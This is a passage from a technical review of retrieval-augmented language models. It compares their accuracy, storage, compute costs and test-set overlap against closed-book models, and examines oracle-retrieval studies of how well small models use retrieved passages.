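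Their comparison of two model families bears more directly on the division between skills and facts. The Pythia models were trained on up to 300 billion tokens, and most of the OLMo models on up to 2 trillion tokens of better text. With retrieval, both families improved similarly on TriviaQA and Natural Questions as training computation increased. On MMLU and MedQA, Pythia stayed near chance even with 12 billion parameters and retrieval, while OLMo improved. Models seem to learn early in training to copy a fact out of a passage. Reasoning about a passage takes more training, and a datastore can't supply that ability.

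### Searching the text a model trained on

Retrieval can improve a model's answers by supplying new information, by giving it renewed access to text it was trained on, or by adding extra processing. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, separates these three effects. The distinction matters here because searching the training text again would add nothing if training had already stored everything useful in it.

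Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, tested this by using the same datasets for training and retrieval. They trained five models on a mixture of web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers and mathematics, then let the models search the datasets, which total about 1.2 trillion tokens. They express the benefit as a compute multiplier, which is the training computation a closed-book model would need to match each MMLU score with retrieval, divided by the computation actually used. They estimated the computation needed from a curve fitted to the closed-book scores.

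| Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU, closed-book | MMLU, with retrieval | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 147 billion | 48.7 | 60.6 | 5.28 |
| 12.6 billion | 252 billion | 60.2 | 69.4 | 7.17 |
| 23.3 billion | 503 billion | 66.2 | 74.1 | 4.74 |
| 36.8 billion | 786 billion | 71.1 | 77.8 | 4.23 |
| 77.8 billion | 1,573 billion | 76.3 | 81.9 | 2.88 |

In tests by Fang and colleagues, each model with retrieval beat the next larger model without it on MMLU, which Llama 2 had failed to do with MassiveDS. Fang and colleagues used newer retrieval models and always reordered the results, so weaker retrieval may partly explain the earlier failure. About 14% of the MMLU questions appeared in the datasets, but removing documents that overlapped with questions barely changed the results, so leaked questions don't explain the gain. On average, retrieval improved results as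 much as a 4.86-fold increase in training computation would have. This multiplier fell to 2.88 for the largest model, so retrieval saves proportionally less training computation as models grow.

For the smallest model, the team also limited the datastore to exactly the text the model had trained on. With this datastore, the model scored 58.6 on MMLU, compared with 48.7 without retrieval and 60.6 with the full datastore. About five-sixths of the gain came from text the model had already seen. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a model needs to see a fact many times to store it well, because the models in this experiment saw most of the web text at most once.

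The gains extended to skills as well as facts. The average multiplier was 6.16 for science and mathematics subjects and 2.52 for the humanities. When an unmodified Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters searched the same datasets, its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 48.7 to 56.8, although overlap between the datasets and the test was more of a concern there. Fang and colleagues suggested that scientific knowledge may be harder to absorb in training, and that reading extra text may also give the model more computation. A datastore can also hold explanations and worked problems, which help with tasks that a strict division would assign to the weights.

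The effect on factual recall was much larger. On SimpleQA, the same Llama model scored 1.5 without retrieval and 74.0 with it. That equals the best closed-book score in Wizwand's 2026 table, from ERNIE 5.0, although different teams ran the two tests. What the datastore contained mattered a great deal:

| Datastore | SimpleQA |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia, standard copy from 2023 | 55.4 |
| Wikipedia, standard copy from 2025 | 59.1 |
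| Wikipedia, copy from 2025 that keeps more tables and fact boxes | 69.0 |
| The same, plus the other training datasets | 73.7 |
| The same Wikipedia copy, plus other pages cited by SimpleQA's question writers | 85.2 |

The two 2025 copies differ by almost ten points. Standard copies often drop tables, lists and the fact boxes at the side of an article, where many dates and figures appear. Adding the cited pages shows what the system could do if its datastore contained the sources, but someone building a real system wouldn't know in advance which pages to add.

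### A formula for the trade-off

A developer with a fixed collection of text could train on all of it, or train on part and keep the rest in a datastore. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off using models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters. All used the OLMo-2 design. The team varied the training text up to 100 billion tokens and the datastore up to 20 billion, drawing both from the same collection of web pages. In the main experiment, the datastore held only text that the model had not trained on. The model received five retrieved passages with each question.

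For most of the analysis, they measured how probable the model made the correct answer. If an answer of *n* characters has probability *p*, its perplexity is *p*<sup>−1/*n*</sup>. A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of the answer, and higher values mean it found the answer less likely. They fitted this formula separately to each of nine tests:

*L*(*N*, *D*, *R*) = *P*(*N*, *D*) − *C* · (*N* / 10<sup>9</sup>)<sup>−δ</sup> · ((*D* / *N*) / 10)<sup>−ζ</sup> · ln(1 + η*R* / 10<sup>9</sup>)

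*L* is the perplexity of the correct answer. *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *R* the number of tokens in the datastore. *P*(*N*, *D*) is the perplexity without retrieval:

*P*(*N*, *D*) = *A* · (*N* / 10<sup>9</sup>)<sup>−α</sup> + *B* · (*D* / 10<sup>9</sup>)<sup>−β</sup> + *L*<sub>0</sub>

The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the model trains on more text. *A* and *B* set the size of the two terms, and α and β set how quickly they shrink. *L*<sub>0</sub> is the level that would remain with unlimited parameters and training text.

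The rest of the main formula is the reduction due to retrieval, and *C* sets its overall size. If δ is positive, smaller models gain more, and if ζ is positive, models with less training text per parameter gain more. Both were positive on seven of the nine tests. The constant η determines how large the datastore must be before it begins to help.

For Natural Questions, the fitted values are *C* = 0.01321, δ = 0.604, ζ = 0.258 and η = 10<sup>6</sup>. With a billion parameters, ten training tokens per parameter and a datastore of a billion tokens, the two middle factors equal 1, and the reduction is

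0.01321 × ln(1 + 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 0.01321 × 13.8 ≈ 0.18

For a model with 3 billion parameters, 3<sup>−0.604</sup> ≈ 0.52, which cuts the reduction to about 0.09. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Parameters | Training tokens per parameter | Datastore tokens | Reduction in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 136 million | 10 | 1 billion | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 1 billion | 0.18 |
| 1 billion | 100 | 1 billion | 0.10 |
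| 1 billion | 10 | 20 billion | 0.22 |
| 3 billion | 10 | 1 billion | 0.09 |

A reduction of 0.18 in perplexity can greatly change an answer's probability. If perplexity falls from 1.80 (an invented figure) to 1.62, the probability of a ten-character answer nearly triples, from 0.28% to 0.80%, but is still very low.

These figures are rough. On Natural Questions curves not used in the fit, the formula's average error was 5.6%. With *L*<sub>0</sub> at 1.259, that is about 0.07 or more, nearly as large as the whole retrieval effect at 3 billion parameters. Including the retrieval term still improved the predictions, reducing the average error over the nine tests from 9.2% to 6.3%.

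The formula is also unreliable for very small datastores. The fitted value of η was always the highest allowed, 10<sup>6</sup>. Taken literally, this means a datastore of a million tokens would give half the benefit of one with a billion, but the smallest datastore tested was far larger than a million tokens.

Singh and colleagues also found that a datastore with one token per model parameter gave a median of 91% of the largest gain they observed. Expanding the datastore to as much as 20 tokens per parameter added little.

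They then filled the datastore with text the models had trained on. For models with 728 million parameters or more, this produced 72% to 92% of the gain from unseen text. The five-sixths in Fang and colleagues' MMLU experiment falls within that range, although they used a different test and a larger model. The advantage of unseen text was largest for lightly trained models and generally approached zero as training increased. A developer therefore doesn't have to hold much text back from training, because the same documents can also be used for retrieval.

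The team also calculated how many training tokens each datastore token could replace. They found how much training text a closed-book model would need to reach the same perplexity, subtracted the amount the model had used, and divided the difference by the size of the datastore. On Natural Questions, a datastore token was worth 0.23 training tokens for models trained on about one token per parameter, 2.7 at ten per parameter and 13.6 at a hundred. The typical break-even point across tests was around five training tokens per parameter. Below that, it is better to use text for training, because the model has not yet learned enough to do without more of it. These figures leave out the costs of storage and computation, one of the omissions Emadi warns against when using such results to allocate a budget.

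### More likely answers and more correct answers

Singh and colleagues found that small models gained most in the probability of the correct answer, while the larger and more heavily trained models gained most in accuracy on six multiple-choice tests.

This can happen because accuracy also depends on how probable the wrong answers are. A passage about the right subject can make every answer on that subject more likely, including the wrong ones. The table gives invented probabilities for a question with two options. The last column is the correct option's share of the total.

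| Model | Correct option | Wrong option | Share of correct option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, without the passage | 0.01 | 0.02 | 33% |
| Small, with the passage | 0.04 | 0.07 | 36% |
| Large, without the passage | 0.10 | 0.12 | 45% |
| Large, with the passage | 0.15 | 0.10 | 60% |

The passage makes the correct option four times as likely for the small model and one and a half times as likely for the large one. But the small model still chooses the wrong option, while the large model switches to the correct one. The small model had more room to improve because it initially gave the correct option a low probability, but it didn't use the passage to distinguish between the options.

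Singh and colleagues found evidence that the comparison between options causes the reversal. They also scored the models by Brier loss, which measures how far the shares in the last column are from 100% for the correct option and 0% for the others. This loss reflects partial improvement even if the model's choice stays the same. On five of the six tests, the Brier scores showed the same pattern as accuracy. The reversal therefore appears once the score includes the other options, even if the score doesn't depend on which option the model chooses.

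The results provide less evidence about accuracy on open factual questions. The models' exact-match error on Natural Questions and SimpleQA hardly varied, so the team could not fit the formula to it. The gains in the worked example are therefore gains in probability and don't show that these models answered more questions correctly.

Above 3 billion parameters, the pattern seems to change again. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, retrieval added 11.9 points on MMLU for the 6.4-billion-parameter model and 5.5 points for the 77.8-billion-parameter one. One explanation that fits both studies is that gains in multiple-choice accuracy grow with model size until models can use the passages, then shrink as larger models can answer more questions without them. The two experiments differ too much in training text and retrieval to tell at what size the gains would start to shrink.

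### Whether larger datastores keep helping

Singh and colleagues' results suggest that a datastore needs only about one token per parameter, while Shao and colleagues saw no clear limit at more than a trillion tokens. Part of the disagreement comes from how the gains are described. In the formula, every tenfold increase in the datastore reduces perplexity on Natural Questions by the same amount, about 0.03 for the billion-parameter model in the example. On a logarithmic axis, which Shao and colleagues use in their plots, this is a straight line that doesn't level off. The same gain looks like saturation when compared with the 0.18 reduction from the first billion tokens. Extending the formula to 1.4 trillion tokens, far beyond the tested range, would give a total reduction of about 0.28.

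The contents of the datastores probably matter more. MassiveDS includes Wikipedia, and a random 1% sample of the datastore holds about 1% of its Wikipedia text, so a larger sample is more likely to include the page with the answer. Singh and colleagues sampled up to 20 billion tokens from general web pages. The passages they inspected for factual questions were often on the right topic but lacked the name or date that the question asked for. A modest sample can supply text on the right topic for many questions, and adding more general web text after that helps little.

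The SimpleQA results from Fang and colleagues support this explanation. They limited each of their five models to a datastore about the size of its own training text. Scores depended heavily on whether the datastore included all of Wikipedia, as it did only for the three largest models.

Shao and colleagues also saw their clearest gains in the accuracy of models with at least 7 billion parameters, while the 91% figure is based on answer probabilities in models with at most 3 billion. Smaller models may benefit little from a better passage even when the datastore contains one.

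One token per parameter is a poor rule for sizing a factual datastore. Under it, a billion-parameter model would have a billion tokens to search, about a third of the Wikipedia collection that Zhao and colleagues used.

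## Were the comparisons fair, and what does each side cost?

The best-known results for retrieval compare model sizes. REALM beat a closed-book model more than 30 times its size, and Atlas beat PaLM, which is about 50 times larger. In a 2026 review of the evidence on allocating AI budgets, Emadi argues that such a size ratio can guide spending only if the two systems have access to the same text and similar training, and if the costs include processing the retrieved passages. Neither comparison met these conditions. Some of the differences helped the retrieval system and others helped the closed-book model, so correcting for them doesn't always shrink retrieval's lead.

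### What a parameter count leaves out

The ratios include only the models' parameters and leave out the datastore. Atlas's index of 387 million passage vectors takes up 587 gigabytes, while its 11 billion parameters take up 22 gigabytes at two bytes each. At the same precision, PaLM's 540 billion parameters take up 1,080 gigabytes. Izacard and colleagues kept Atlas's index in the memory of graphics processors to make searching fast. The table adds Atlas's weights and index together.

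| Atlas version | Weights (GB) | Index (GB) | Total (GB) | PaLM's weights divided by total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia and web index | 22 | 587 | 609 | 1.8 |
| The same index, compressed | 22 | 50 | 72 | 15 |
| Wikipedia index | 22 | 49 | 71 | 15 |
| The same index, compressed | 22 | 4 | 26 | 42 |

By this measure, PaLM is less than twice the size of the Atlas that beat it. Compressing the vectors, by storing each one less precisely, restores much of the size ratio. Izacard and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter Atlas lost little accuracy on Natural Questions when compressed to the sizes in the table. The text of the passages takes up another 11 gigabytes for Wikipedia or 130 for the full collection, but it can stay on an ordinary disk.

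The storage gap is far wider for RETRO, which beat the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher at predicting text. Borgeaud and colleagues put the index for RETRO's full datastore at 93 terabytes, while Gopher's weights would fit in 0.56 terabytes. RETRO has 37 times fewer parameters than Gopher, but with its index it takes up about 166 times as much storage.

Searching an index takes much less computation per number than running a model takes per parameter. A model uses its parameters for every token it reads or writes, while a search uses each number in the index at most once per question. Comparing a question with every vector in Atlas's large index takes about 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations, a tiny part of the computation behind an answer. Counting the index as part of the model's size therefore makes sense if memory is scarce, but it overstates how much computation the system needs.

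### Fine-tuning against prompting

Atlas was fine-tuned on each of its 64 examples about 15 times (30 steps of 32 examples), while PaLM only had examples in its input. The team did not fine-tune PaLM, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

Fine-tuning on 64 examples can't supply the missing facts. The closed-book version of the 3-billion-parameter Atlas had the same fine-tuning and scored only 6.5 on Natural Questions. But fine-tuning may have helped Atlas use the retrieved passages and phrase its answers in the expected form.

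Part of Atlas's advantage over PaLM may come from training that a larger model could also have had. A comparison with Gopher suggests this. With Google Search and 15 worked examples, the 280-billion-parameter Gopher scored at best 38.4 on Natural Questions. Izacard and colleagues fine-tuned Atlas on the same 15 examples and gave it 50 passages per question, and it scored 38.7 with 25 times fewer parameters. Because both models had retrieved text, that access can't explain how the smaller one kept up. The likelier reasons are Atlas's long practice with retrieved passages and its fine-tuning, although the two systems also searched different collections.

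### The date of the index

Google users typed the queries in Natural Questions within a short period, and many of the answers have changed since. The reference answer to "When did Ireland last beat England at Twickenham" is 2018, but Ireland won there again in 2022. Izacard and colleagues measured the effect of such changes by fine-tuning Atlas with five different copies of Wikipedia as its index.

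| Date of the Wikipedia copy | 64 examples | Full training set |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | 44.7 | 63.2 |
| December 2018 | 45.1 | 64.0 |
| August 2019 | 44.1 | 62.4 |
| December 2020 | 44.0 | 61.1 |
| December 2021 | 41.3 | 59.6 |

Atlas's score of 42.4 in the comparison with PaLM came from the 2021 copy combined with web pages. PaLM scored 39.6, so Atlas's lead would have been 5.5 points with the 2018 copy alone and 1.7 with the 2021 copy alone. On a test of 3,610 questions, two equally accurate systems can differ by about two points by chance, so the 1.7-point lead is doubtful.

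The ratio of parameters is just as sensitive. With the 2018 copy, the 3-billion-parameter Atlas scored about 41, which is 3.7 points less than the 11-billion-parameter version but still better than PaLM, a model 180 times the size of the smaller Atlas. A researcher could therefore have reported a win over a model 180 times larger, or no clear win, depending on the index date and reader size.

Using the 2018 copy of Wikipedia favours retrieval, because choosing it requires knowing when the questions were written, and a system in use wouldn't have that kind of hint about the answers its users expect. With a newer copy, Atlas loses points for some answers that are correct today. A closed-book model can lose points the same way, but its developers can't replace its training text to match the test.

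RAG used the December 2018 copy too, so its score on Natural Questions probably includes some of this benefit. After training on the full set, Atlas scored 4.4 points higher with the best date than with the worst. RAG led the best closed-book T5 by 7.9 points, so an effect of that size would reduce its lead but not remove it.

### Questions the models had already seen

The questions in these tests were divided at random into training and test sets, and many test questions have near-copies in the training set. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) checked 1,000 test questions from each of three datasets. For each one, annotators looked through up to 50 training questions with similar answers and marked any that asked the same thing. One test question was "who plays max voice in a goofy movie", and the training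 set had "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

| Question set | Test questions with a paraphrase in training | Test answers that also occur in training |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| TriviaQA | 33.6% | 71.7% |
| WebQuestions | 27.5% | 57.9% |

A model trained on all these questions could answer about a third of the test from memory. Lewis and colleagues scored several systems separately on repeated questions, new questions whose answers occur in the training set, and new questions with new answers. The results for Natural Questions are below. The last row is for a program that returns the answer to the most similar training question.

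| System | All questions | Repeated questions | New questions, repeated answers | New questions, new answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B, closed-book | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART-large, closed-book | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| Most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

Overlap between the training and test sets helped the closed-book models most. T5 beat both retrieval systems on repeated questions but fell far behind on the rest. RAG's lead over T5 was 7.9 points on the whole test and 15.4 on questions with new answers. The lead may have widened partly because answers that recur in training tend to be common, such as countries and famous people, while the others are more obscure. On WebQuestions, where RAG's overall lead was less than a point, T5 was slightly ahead on questions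 with new answers (22.0 against 21.1).

The table also compares models of nearly the same size. RAG's reader is BART-large, which scored 26.5 without retrieval, no better than the program that copies the answer to the most similar training question. Retrieval raised the overall score to 44.5, and the score on questions with new answers from 0.8 to 24.8.

This kind of overlap can't explain Atlas's result against PaLM, because Atlas trained on only 64 of the questions.

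### Copying from the datastore

RETRO's results raise a different problem, since a model can easily predict a test document if it can retrieve a near-copy. Borgeaud and colleagues removed training documents that were at least 80% similar to a test document, but shorter stretches of shared text remained. On Wikitext103, a test made from Wikipedia articles, perplexity (lower is better) was 22.96 for the closed-book model, 18.97 for RETRO with Wikipedia as its datastore, and 3.92 with the full datastore. The team attributed the last figure partly to overlap that its filter had missed.

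The RETRO team measured overlap by finding the longest run of tokens that each 64-token test chunk shared with any of its ten nearest neighbours in the training data. They then recalculated the scores without the chunks above a given level of overlap. Both RETRO and the closed-book models did better on chunks with more overlap, but RETRO benefited more because it can copy directly. RETRO also beat the closed-book models on Wikipedia articles written or heavily edited after the team collected its data, so copying whole passages can't fully explain its advantage.

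*On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* examines the same question token by token, using a reimplementation of RETRO with 425 million parameters. For each token to be predicted, the team counted how many consecutive tokens, ending with that one, also appeared in a retrieved chunk. If the text reads "the capital of Australia is Canberra" and the longest such match is "Australia is Canberra", the count for "Canberra" is three (treating each word as one token).

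Retrieval reduced the average prediction loss by 11%, with almost all of the improvement on tokens that overlapped with the retrieved text. On tokens with no overlap, it made predictions slightly worse on balance. Even one or two shared tokens helped, so limiting the analysis to chunks with fewer than eight, as Borgeaud and colleagues did, doesn't rule out copying. The result may not hold exactly for the 7.5-billion-parameter RETRO, because the reimplementation used only about 2.5% as much data as the original and its closed-book baseline was the same model with retrieval switched off.

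This weakens the claim that RETRO matches much larger models as a general writer of text. It matters less for factual questions, where the system is supposed to copy the right name from the right passage. Practice at copying during pretraining also seems to help with answering questions. According to *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, RETRO answered questions considerably better than a GPT model that had retrieval only during fine-tuning.

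Test questions can leak into a datastore as well. Izacard and colleagues estimated that 2.8% of the MMLU exam questions appeared in Atlas's web pages. When they removed the suspect passages, the score of a version trained on all the subjects together fell only from 56.4 to 55.8. The training data for the largest closed-book models ran to as many as 1.4 trillion tokens, about 35 times as much text as Atlas's index held, and probably contained more of these questions. Researchers can't remove a passage from a trained model and rerun the test as they can with an index, so leakage may favour the closed-book models by an unknown amount.

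### When the datastore lacks the answer

Retrieval's biggest advantage in these comparisons is that the test answers are known to be in Wikipedia, whereas a closed-book model may not have them in its parameters. Some of Atlas's experiments increased this advantage by using a filtered version of Natural Questions, which left out questions that couldn't be answered from an August 2019 copy of Wikipedia.

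A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. RAG scored 44.5 on Natural Questions overall and 11.8 on questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. If a quarter of the answers were missing from its datastore at random, its score would fall to about

0.75 × 44.5 + 0.25 × 11.8 ≈ 36.3

which is slightly below T5's 36.6. The estimate is crude, because the questions on which RAG's search failed were probably harder than average. But it suggests that RAG's advantage over T5 depended on a fairly complete datastore.

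### A stricter comparison

Emadi distinguishes two kinds of fair test. A controlled comparison changes only one thing, so that any difference in results can be traced to it. A deployment comparison gives each system its best setup and an equal opportunity for tuning, to help people choose which one to use. The comparison of Atlas with PaLM is neither, since the two differed in almost every way and only Atlas was fine-tuned.

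Izacard and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison on MMLU. They started closed-book T5 models from the same weights as Atlas, trained them on the same text for the same number of steps and fine-tuned them on the same exam questions.

| Model | Parameters | Five examples per subject | With 95,000 extra questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, closed-book | 11 billion | 36.1 | 54.0 |
| Atlas | 770 million | 38.9 | 56.3 |
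| Atlas | 11 billion | 43.4 | 65.8 |

The 770-million-parameter Atlas beat a closed-book model 14 times its size by more than two points in both conditions. When the team repeated the five-example test five times with the largest Atlas, the standard deviation of the scores was only 0.5 points, so the gap is unlikely to be noise. A ratio of 14 is less striking than 50, but these two models had the same training text and fine-tuning. The test also used exam questions, whose answers are harder to look up than those in Natural Questions. The 7-billion-parameter Gopher beat the 280-billion-parameter version in a similarly controlled comparison, a ratio of 40, but the larger model was closed-book and did poorly on the test.

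### Computation per question

A smaller model doesn't necessarily need less computation to answer a question, because it has to read the passages. A standard estimate allows two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition:

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Atlas reads 40 passages per question. Izacard and colleagues limited each passage, together with the question, to 384 tokens, for a maximum of 15,360. If the passages come to 10,000 tokens, an 11-billion-parameter model needs 2 × 11 billion × 10,000 = 2.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations. If the question and answer together take 25 tokens, a 540-billion-parameter model without retrieval needs 2.7 × 10<sup>13</sup>. On these assumptions, the small model uses about eight times as much computation as the large one.

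PaLM's few-shot prompt can reverse this, because it adds worked examples to the input. At 25 tokens each, 64 examples would add 1,600 tokens, and the large model would then need 1.8 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations, eight times as many as the small one. But the examples are the same for every question, so a program can process them once and cache the intermediate results. Each further question then takes little more computation than it would without the examples.

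Atlas's design also reduces the computation it needs. The encoder processes the passages, while the decoder mainly processes the short answer. If the encoder has about half of the parameters, reading the passages takes about half as many operations as it would if the whole model processed them.

| Model and method | Tokens processed | Operations per question |
|---|---|---|
| 540 billion parameters, examples cached | 25 | 2.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> |
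| 540 billion parameters, examples processed every time | 1,625 | 1.8 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 11 billion parameters, all used on every token | 10,000 | 2.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| 11 billion parameters, passages through the encoder only | 10,000 | 1.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> |

With efficient versions of both, the small model still needs about four times as much computation per question. It would have to process less text to use less computation than the large model. An ordinary 11-billion-parameter model can process about 1,200 tokens (540/11 × 25), enough for about nine 100-word passages, before it uses more computation than the large model with cached examples.

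Newer designs can raise or lower this limit. If the large model is a mixture-of-experts model that uses a tenth of its parameters for each token, the limit drops to about 120 tokens, less than one passage. If the large model reasons for 1,000 tokens before answering and the small one doesn't, the limit rises to about 50,000 tokens.

Operation counts don't reliably predict response time. A processor can read many passage tokens at once, but a model writes its answer one token at a time, and the hardware must fetch the model's weights from memory for each one. A small model can therefore respond sooner than a large one even when it performs more operations. Retrieval adds delay because the reader can't start until the search finishes. RETRO's local search took about 10 milliseconds. A web search also has to send the query over a network and may then have to download pages.

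Retrieval takes much more computation when the model tries many candidate answers. According to Izacard and colleagues, the best method for Gopher with Google Search ran the 280-billion-parameter model 450 times per question, and the simpler rule ran it 50 times. Comparing those scores with closed-book Gopher's therefore gives little evidence about whether search saves computation at the same model size.

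### Training, updating and the number of questions

The small model took less computation to train. Izacard and colleagues put Atlas's training at 3.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, compared with 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> for GPT-3 and 5.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> for Chinchilla. PaLM needed about 50 times as many as Atlas. Almost all of Atlas's total went into the original training of T5. Refreshing the index every 1,000 steps added about 30% to the retrieval stage in experiments with the 3-billion-parameter version, but that stage took orders of magnitude less computation than T5's training.

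Which system is cheaper overall depends on how many questions it will answer. Emadi adds up the cost of a system over its lifetime as

*C*<sub>life</sub> = *C*<sub>dev</sub> + *C*<sub>update</sub> + *N* · *C*<sub>run</sub>

where *C*<sub>dev</sub> is the cost of building it, *C*<sub>update</sub> the cost of keeping it current, *N* the number of questions and *C*<sub>run</sub> the average cost of answering one. A system that is expensive to build but cheap to run pays off only if people use it enough.

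Training PaLM took about 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> more operations than training Atlas. With the efficient versions in the table above, PaLM uses about 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> fewer operations per question, so it would have to answer around 20 billion questions to make up the difference. A very popular service might reach that number, but a company's internal help desk would not. A buyer may also reasonably ignore the training compute if the large model already exists and serves many other purposes. Emadi accepts both ways of counting as long as the comparison makes clear which one it uses.

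The same calculation applies to the compute multipliers that Fang and colleagues reported in 2025, which Emadi warns are not savings in money. Their 6.4-billion-parameter model, trained on 147 billion tokens, had a multiplier of 5.28. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and training token, retrieval replaced about 2.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations of further training. If each question requires reading 5,000 extra tokens, the added computation uses up that saving after about 380 million questions. (This assumes the extra training would have gone into a model of the same size. A larger model would also cost more to run.)

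Retrieval has a much clearer advantage when a system needs up-to-date information. A new copy of Wikipedia has about 37 million passages of some 100 tokens each. Encoding them with Atlas's 110-million-parameter retriever takes about 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, roughly as many as answering 7,000 questions. Doing this every day for a year would take less than 1% of the computation used to train Atlas. Developers can also update a closed-book model by training it further on new text instead of starting again, but they have to check that it has learned the new facts and kept the old ones.

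Emadi gives an invented example that can include money as well as computation. A large closed-book model costs 5,000 units to build and 0.04 per question, and a retrieval system of equal quality costs 1,600 to build and 0.09 per question. They cost the same after

(5,000 − 1,600) / (0.09 − 0.04) = 68,000 questions

and retrieval is cheaper below that number. If keeping the large model up to date costs 1,000 units more than updating the datastore, the break-even point rises to 88,000 questions. If instead the retrieval system pays a search engine another 0.01 per question, it falls to about 57,000.

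Published comparisons often leave out some of these costs, but a ranking can still be reliable if the missing amounts are small enough. Emadi's test is whether the cheaper system's omitted costs could exceed the other system's by more than the reported saving. At 30,000 questions in the original example, the retrieval system costs 4,300 units and the large model 6,200, a saving of 1,900. An unreported search fee of more than about 0.063 units per question would make the large model cheaper.

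## Can a small model use the text it is given?

Retrieval is useful only if the model can find the answer in the passages. Two studies tested this by giving small models a passage that contained the answer, and they reached opposite conclusions. *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (Maekawa, Iso et al., 2024) found that Flan-T5-small, a Google model with about 60 million parameters, answered 78.1% of questions correctly. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) found that a model with 7 billion parameters correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had missed without a passage. The passages also made it miss 42% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

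Both studies call this condition oracle retrieval, but they chose their passages in very different ways.

### Two oracle experiments

Pandey took 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA. The datastore held 500,000 passages of 100 words, about 2% of the English Wikipedia. For each question, a program searched the datastore for a passage containing the reference answer and put it first among the retrieved passages. It found one for 756 of the 1,000 questions, and the main results cover only those.

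Each model first answered without retrieval. Pandey labelled a question "known" if the answer was an exact match and "unknown" otherwise, so the closed-book score is 100 on known questions and 0 on unknown ones. The table shows how the same model did when it received passages. "Search" means passages found by E5, a retriever that compares vectors as DPR does.

| Model | Unknown, search | Unknown, oracle | Known, search | Known, oracle |
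|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 4.6 | 10.0 | 36.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 6.2 | 12.8 | 46.4 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.0 | 14.6 | 48.8 | 58.4 |

The largest of these models knew 18.5% of the answers. Search therefore changed its overall score by

0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 ≈ −3.0 points

while oracle passages raised it by about 4.2. Pandey concluded that the main problem for small models is using the passages, not finding them.

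Maekawa and colleagues built a test, WiTQA, from 14,837 facts in Wikidata, such as where the novelist Ellen Litman studied (the University of Pittsburgh). For each fact, they collected Wikipedia passages that mention both the subject and the answer. They scored how well each passage supported the fact using an entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another, and kept the best passage. GPT-3.5 wrote a question for each fact and tried to answer it from the passage. If it failed, it rewrote the question, for up to three rounds, and people rewrote the 5% that still didn't work. The passages average about 214 characters, or roughly two sentences. A response counted as correct if it contained the reference answer.

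### A passage can contain the answer without supporting it

One of Pandey's questions asks which country the Jutland Peninsula is in. The reference answer is Denmark. Here are two invented passages:

- "Jutland is a peninsula in northern Europe that forms the mainland part of Denmark."
- "The band toured Norway, Sweden and Denmark in the spring of 1994 before returning to the studio."

Both would count as oracle passages in Pandey's experiment because both contain the word "Denmark". But the passage about the band doesn't support the answer. A model given that passage can only answer from its parameters, and if it answers wrongly, the experiment counts that as a failure to use the text.

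Pandey accepts that "some oracle passages may contain incidental answer mentions", and the retrieval results suggest that a large share did. A 2% sample of Wikipedia will usually lack the article a question is about, yet 76% of the questions had a matching passage. E5 placed a passage with the answer in its top 20 for only about 34% of the questions. DPR, a much older retriever, reached 78.4% on Natural Questions while searching about forty times as many passages. If Pandey's datastore had held real evidence for three-quarters of the questions, E5 should have found it far more often.

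A model that reads well can still score poorly if many of the oracle passages don't support the answer. Suppose that a quarter of them do, and that the model answers correctly on 80% of those and on none of the others. It would score 20%. Pandey repeated the analysis without the lowest-scoring 15% of the passages, and the scores changed by no more than a point. But that check would have revealed the problem only if the useless passages were a small minority.

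On known questions, oracle passages harmed the 1.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter models about as much as ordinary search results did (the differences were not statistically significant). Pandey inferred that the presence of text does the damage, whatever its quality. But if the oracle passages were useless, the two conditions may have been of similar quality, which would also explain the result.

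The best evidence comes from *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025), which also used Natural Questions but gave each model the passage that the dataset's annotators had marked as containing the answer. Qwen2.5 scored 82.4% with 7 billion parameters and 80.9% with 3 billion. Pandey got 14.6% and 12.8% with the same two models on unknown questions. The comparison isn't exact, since Amiraz and colleagues included questions the models could answer from memory and left out those for which their retriever found nothing relevant. Neither difference could plausibly account for a gap of more than 65 points.

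### Scoring, compression and training

Scoring by exact match explains a smaller part of the gap. When asked for the capital of Australia, Pandey's 3-billion-parameter model replied, "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which was selected as the capital in 1908." Exact match gives this answer zero, but the rule that Maekawa and colleagues used would count it as correct. Accepting such answers raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 14.6% to about 21%. Doing so may also have reduced the loss on known questions, because a model given a passage often adds "according to the context" to an answer that would otherwise be only a word or two.

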